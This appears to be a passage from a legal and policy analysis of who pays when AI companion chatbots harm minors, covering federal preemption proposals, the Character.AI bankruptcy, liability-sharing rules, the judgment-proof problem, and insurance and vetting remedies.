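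Ambrose would also have parents set a "child flag" on a device. Sites with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag before blocking young users. This protects privacy, but the study app doesn't have age-restricted content, so its builder might never have to check.

Ambrose warns of a patchwork, citing nearly 100 state chatbot bills. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *AI Chatbots* (2026) counted around 100 bills introduced that year, but only 16 signed into law. Sixteen different laws can still be a nuisance for a small builder, particularly when they require notices at different intervals. Differences in liability are easier to manage, because a company can reduce its exposure everywhere by making one safer product. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*, a one-page summary from the sponsors, similarly argues in the bill's favour that it doesn't prescribe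 particular steps for developing AI.

### Federal plans to override state law

Congress could end the patchwork of state laws by overriding them, but it has passed none of the current proposals to do so. President Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025, told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told White House advisers to draft a federal replacement. The order said the replacement should not override lawful state protections for child safety, but it made no such exception for the court challenges. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so California's chatbot laws remain in force unless a court blocks them or Congress overrides them.

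The plans in Congress vary widely in what they would leave to the states:

| Plan | Effect on state law |
|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act, September 2025 | Overrides only conflicting laws and allows stronger protections |
| Trump America AI Act, draft of March 2026 | Overrides some AI rules but allows stronger protections |
| House draft, June 2026 | Overrides laws on model development for three years, but not laws on use or deployment |
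| White House offer, June 2026 | Would block state AI laws in exchange for federal online-safety laws |
| Senate negotiators' draft, September 2026 | Would override state AI laws and create a federal duty of care |

Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, wrote the House draft, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would exempt most existing chatbot laws from preemption because they regulate the company that offers a chatbot. But a state that adopted the Future of Life Institute bill might be unable to enforce its requirements for how developers design their models. The draft could thus suspend the provider's duties and keep the builder's, even though Congress had not decided that builders alone should be responsible for harm to children.

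Trahan has since proposed a separate liability bill, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose AI agents cause harm (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The bill may not fit the study app well, because the teenager was the companion's user rather than a third party, and the companion gave her advice instead of acting for her.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act would impose a duty of care on developers and deployers. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) explains that the draft is meant to create a single federal rulebook but may leave states considerable room to apply their general consumer-protection laws. That would disappoint companies that want uniform rules, but it could preserve lawsuits like the one eight states brought against OpenAI in October.

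The White House offer is harder to judge. Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, reported that in return for preemption of state AI laws, the administration would support the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), federal age verification and a law against unauthorised digital replicas of people. Free-speech groups objected. Nonnecke notes that the Senate version of KOSA imposes a duty to prevent harm to minors, but only on "covered platforms". Replacing state chatbot laws with KOSA would protect the study app's users only if "covered platforms" included a companion that talks privately to one person.

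According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the Senate negotiators' draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. For families, the right to sue would matter as much as the duty. A federal law could give model providers a duty for the first time and still leave an injured teenager with a weaker claim than she would have under state law, if it overrode the right to sue that SB 1119 gives Californian families and left enforcement to the government.

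## Who pays when the app builder cannot

A family can win its case against the study app's builder and still collect very little, because a small app company owns few assets and can close within months. Even well-known chatbot companies can run out of money. Investors valued Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI, at $1 billion in 2023, and it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026.

### The Character.AI bankruptcy

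Character Technologies filed in Delaware on October 12 under Chapter 11, the part of US bankruptcy law that lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells its business. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports that the company told the court it filed because of high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". The company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. By August 2026 it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

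Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reported that legal costs contributed to Character.ai's failure, but that by the company's own account the business was unsustainable even without them. The case is therefore weak evidence that liability for harm to children will ruin chatbot companies.

To save money, Character Technologies stopped developing its own foundation models and further trained open-weight ones instead. This brought it closer to the study app's position.

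Character.AI reported assets of between $50 million and $100 million, according to *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. The company had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Disney opened the bidding with $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's technology.

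Disney won that licence at the auction in December. The app, the brand and the AI models went to Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company formed in November, for $24.7 million in cash plus other consideration (The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026)). Neither sale is final. The court scheduled a hearing on both for December 7 and 8.

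The two bids total $44.7 million in cash, but much of that may never reach people with injury claims. If losses continued at August's rate, the company would use up more than $20 million between its filing and the planned completion of the sales on December 31. Lawyers, bankers and any secured lenders are also paid before ordinary creditors.

#### The families and the states

Five families agreed to settle with Character Technologies and Google in January. Any family that received its money before Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy can probably keep it. If the company still owed a family part of its settlement at that point, the family became a creditor for that part. The family could still collect whatever Google had separately promised to pay, because Google isn't bankrupt.

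Families who have not yet sued are in a worse position, and some may not know that they have a claim. A parent who discovers old conversations in 2027 could find that the deadline for claims has passed and the money is gone.

The state attorneys general intervened mainly to protect current users and their data. On October 14 they told the court that any sale had to address child safety, age checks and privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They wanted the buyer to check ages with more than a stated birth date, limit minors' open-ended chats, remove characters posing as therapists or doctors, and let users delete their data before the sale. The states had been negotiating similar terms with the company but had not reached an agreement when it filed for bankruptcy.

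Character.ai's draft sale contract included none of the states' nine conditions on user data (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). In November, 42 attorneys general moved to block the sale. They said the data included chats from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million belonging to minors. The judge let Smirks and Pangs open the bidding for the app only if it disclosed its backer (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

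Character Technologies now says that no under-18 accounts or associated data will go to the buyer (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026)). This concession depends on the company knowing which users are minors. The states had argued that poor age checks between 2022 and 2025 probably caused it to record many children as adults. If so, those children's chats could still be transferred.

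Excluding children's accounts from the sale also creates a problem for injury claims. The chats in those accounts may be the best evidence of what a character told a child, so someone has to preserve them if the old company closes. Deleting them would protect privacy but hurt any family that hasn't yet filed a claim.

### What Chapter 11 does to an injury claim

When an app builder files for bankruptcy, most lawsuits against it automatically stop. An injured child's family must then file a claim in the bankruptcy case by a deadline. The bankruptcy judge can estimate the claim's value so that the case can move forward, but the family generally keeps its right to have another court decide how much the company owes.

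An injury claim usually ranks as unsecured debt, alongside suppliers' unpaid bills. Suppose the study app's builder has $500,000 left after paying its secured lender and the costs of the case. If it owes the family $5 million and other unsecured creditors $1 million, each gets about 8 cents on the dollar, and the family receives about $417,000. The model provider could be one of those other creditors if the builder hadn't paid the provider's bills.

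When a bankrupt app builder sells its app, the family usually can't pursue the new owner for an injury that happened before the sale. Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) describes how a bankrupt company can sell assets "free and clear" of claims if it meets certain conditions. Creditors then seek payment from the sale money. Buyers pay more for an app that comes without old lawsuits, which can help creditors as a group, including families.

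Smirks and Pangs asked explicitly for this kind of protection. According to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, its November contract required the court to find that it had no liability for "any user interactions" before the sale closed. The contract set no privacy or safety rules for the buyer afterwards. A new owner would still be responsible for its own conduct, so a teenager hurt after the sale could sue it if it kept a dangerous companion chatbot running.

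#### Can a bankruptcy plan release the model provider?

The builder's bankruptcy doesn't normally stop the family from suing the model provider. But courts sometimes pause such a suit if the bankrupt builder would have to cover the provider's losses under an indemnity.

A permanent release is much harder to get. In *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024), the bankrupt maker of the opioid OxyContin had a plan that would protect its owners, the Sacklers, from victims' lawsuits. The Sacklers, who weren't bankrupt themselves, had offered up to $6 billion in return. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that a Chapter 11 plan can't impose such a release on victims who don't consent. The study app's plan therefore couldn't cancel the family's claim against the provider unless the family agreed.

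The ruling did not bar releases that victims consent to, but judges disagree about what counts as consent. Some plans treat people as consenting unless they return an opt-out form. In *Smallhold* (2024), a Delaware bankruptcy judge held that silence alone was not consent for creditors who hadn't voted on a plan. Another judge might decide differently, so a family in the study-app case should still read every form and return any opt-out.

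The builder can give up its own claims against the provider, such as one for breach of contract. Disney's proposed sale order also contains releases, according to Character Technologies' *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), and Disney is buying some of the company's legal claims. But a child's injury claim against a supplier belongs to the child, so the bankrupt company cannot sell it. *Purdue* concerned a plan, not a sale, but it would be odd if a company could avoid the ruling by selling its assets first.

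### How much the family receives

Suppose a court values the 15-year-old's injuries at $5 million and finds the builder 70% at fault and the provider 30%. The builder can pay only $500,000 and, for simplicity, has no other creditors. These figures are invented.

| Rule | Builder pays | Provider pays | Family receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law shields the provider | $0.5 million | Nothing | $0.5 million |
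| Each company pays only its own share | $0.5 million | $1.5 million | $2 million |
| California's mixed rule | $0.5 million | $2.7 million | $3.2 million |
| Joint and several liability | $0.5 million | $4.5 million | $5 million |

Under joint and several liability, the provider pays whatever the builder can't, so here it pays 90% of the damages even though it bears only 30% of the fault. That looks unfair to the provider, but the alternative is to leave the teenager, who was not at fault, with a $3 million loss.

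States resolve this conflict differently. Florida, where Garcia sued, generally makes each defendant pay only its own share. Texas generally holds a defendant jointly liable only if it is more than 50% at fault. In this example, that defendant would be the builder, which has no more money, so the family would receive $2 million in either state.

#### California's mixed rule

California voters adopted a compromise, Proposition 51, in 1986. Defendants remain jointly liable for economic losses, such as medical bills and lost earnings, but each pays only its own share of non-economic losses, such as pain and distress.

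Suppose the award consists of $2 million for economic loss and $3 million for non-economic loss. If the builder's $500,000 is divided between them in the same proportion, it covers $200,000 of the economic loss. The provider must pay the remaining $1.8 million, plus $900,000 for its 30% share of the non-economic loss. The family receives $3.2 million of the $5 million. Under this rule, a teenager with high medical bills recovers a larger share of the award than one who suffers just as much but whose treatment costs less.

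However, in *Wimberly v. Derby Cycle* (1997), a California appeals court held that companies in the same product's supply chain can't use Proposition 51 to reduce their strict liability for an injury caused by the product's defect. If the model was a defective component of the study app, the family could therefore collect the full $5 million.

That result requires the provider to be strictly liable for a defective component. If a jury found the provider only negligent, the mixed rule would apply and the family would receive $1.8 million less. More than a third of this family's compensation could thus depend on the disputed question of whether software is a product.

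### Why the provider's indemnity fails

If the builder is insolvent, the provider has a contractual right to $4.5 million under the indemnity but cannot collect it. Bankruptcy law generally puts the injured person's claim ahead of a reimbursement claim by a company liable for the same injury, so the provider can't use the indemnity to claim the builder's last $500,000 ahead of the family.

An indemnity from a small start-up gives the provider little protection, unlike one from a large health company. A provider that expects to bear the loss has a reason to ask what a start-up is building before selling it access to a model. It has less reason to ask if the law shields it from liability or makes it liable only for its own share.

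### The judgment-proof problem

A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages it owes. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the legal economist Steven Shavell argued that such a company takes too little care because it can't lose more than it owns.

Suppose the study app has a 0.2% chance each year of causing a $5 million injury, and a filter for eating-disorder conversations would halve that risk for $2,000 a year. The filter would prevent $5,000 of expected harm a year, so it is worth buying. But the builder can lose only $500,000. Under strict liability, the filter would save the builder an average of $500 a year, so a builder that considered only its own costs wouldn't install it.

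Negligence law gives the builder a stronger incentive, because taking reasonable care lets the builder avoid liability altogether. The filter would then save it an average of $1,000 a year, which would justify buying an $800 filter but not a $2,000 one. Under strict liability, the same builder would refuse to buy even the $800 filter. Shavell also found that, in general, negligence can keep a company careful with fewer assets than strict liability requires, but not if its assets are too low.

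Shavell identified two other effects. Companies may enter a dangerous business that wouldn't be profitable if they had to pay for all the harm they caused. They also have little reason to buy full insurance, because much of the premium would cover harm they could never have paid for themselves. For the study app, full cover at a fair premium would cost about $10,000 a year before the insurer's expenses, while the builder's own expected loss is only $1,000.

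People who run companies also care about children, their reputations and keeping the business alive, so Shavell's argument doesn't imply that every small builder will be careless. But it weakens the case for laws that make only the builder liable. The previous section's calculations assumed that a liable company pays in full. A builder that pays only a tenth of the damages will be less willing to rewrite its prompt or pay more for a safer model than those calculations suggest.

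### Insurance, bonds and vetting

Compulsory insurance would give the family an insurer to collect from. It could also restore the builder's reason to take care if the insurer checked the app. In the example, installing the $2,000 filter would cut the fair premium from $10,000 to $5,000, saving the builder $3,000 overall.

But the insurer has to know whether the filter works. In *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance as Solutions to the Judgment-Proof Problem* (2005), Shavell concluded that compulsory insurance works well when insurers can observe how careful their customers are. If they can't, insurance can further weaken the incentive to be careful, because careless builders pay the same premium as careful ones. Replays and tests with simulated teenagers could help insurers tell careful builders from careless ones, but insurers would have to repeat the tests whenever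 the model or system prompt changed.

A more immediate obstacle is that insurers have been moving away from AI risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, produced optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage and certain other harms. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that excluded AI liabilities.

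Small builders can't assume that another policy will cover the harm. Insurance for technology errors often excludes bodily injury, so an app company can hold two policies and still have no cover for a teenager's hospital stay. Specialist cover exists, but it may be narrow. In 2025, Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering AI insurance through Lloyd's of London. The policy pays when a tool performs worse than it did in the insurer's initial assessment, so it might not cover a companion app that was dangerous from the start.

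Insurers are understandably cautious because a flaw in a popular model could injure users of hundreds of apps in the same month, whereas a careless driver causes one accident at a time. Insurers also have few past claims to base prices on. A law that required $5 million of cover before insurers were willing to sell it would effectively ban small builders.

A lower insurance requirement would be easier to meet. If the study app's builder had a $1 million policy as well as its own $500,000, and each company had to pay only its share, the family would receive $3 million, $1 million more than without insurance. A smaller policy could still be a significant cost, since the earlier $10,000 estimate for full cover is about 42% of the $24,000 the builder pays for its model each year. Legislators could reasonably limit the requirement to companion chatbots and other apps that pose a clear danger to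 minors.

**Bonds** set money aside in advance. The builder could deposit cash or pay a bonding company to guarantee a fixed amount. This makes sense for modest and fairly predictable losses, but a company worth $500,000 could not afford a $5 million bond, and a $250,000 bond would cover only 5% of the damages. Bonding companies also commonly expect customers to repay any claims they pay, so they may refuse the financially weakest builders or demand collateral. Minimum asset requirements have a similar drawback, according to Shavell's 2005 article, because they can exclude businesses whose benefits exceed the harm they cause.

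**Vetting by the model provider** may be the most practical remedy, because the provider already has a contract with every builder that rents its model. Suppose it costs the provider $2,000 a year to check the study app and confirm that the builder has installed the filter. Keeping the earlier risk and the 70–30 split, the provider's average saving depends on the liability rule:

| Rule | Provider's average annual saving from vetting | Worth $2,000 to the provider? |
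|---|---|---|
| Shielded from liability | $0 | No |
| Pays only its own share | $1,500 | No |
| Joint and several liability | $4,500 | Yes |

The check and the filter together cost $4,000 and prevent $5,000 of expected harm, so in this example the provider vets the builder only under joint liability, which makes it pay the builder's share if the builder is insolvent. This result depends on the invented numbers, and a provider with a larger share of the fault or a cheaper check might vet customers even without joint liability.

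Joint liability could also make providers too cautious. A provider might refuse every small company or copy Google's ban on apps for minors, because turning away a study app costs it only $24,000 a year. Builders could then switch to open-weight models, whose makers can't vet builders. Large companies that make both the model and the app would gain customers from the start-ups that were still shut out.

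A provider could instead arrange a group policy for small builders and add the premium to its usage fees. Ride-hailing is a precedent. Many US states require at least $1 million of liability cover while a driver is carrying a passenger, and the ride-hailing company can provide it. For chatbots, the provider could limit cover to apps that have an age check and a crisis-referral system and have been tested in long conversations. A builder whose app is a homework tool without a companion chatbot would pay less. Insurers would still have to agree to sell the policy, but a provider with millions of dollars in revenue and records of past failures in its customers' apps has a better chance of persuading them than a start-up with 15 employees.
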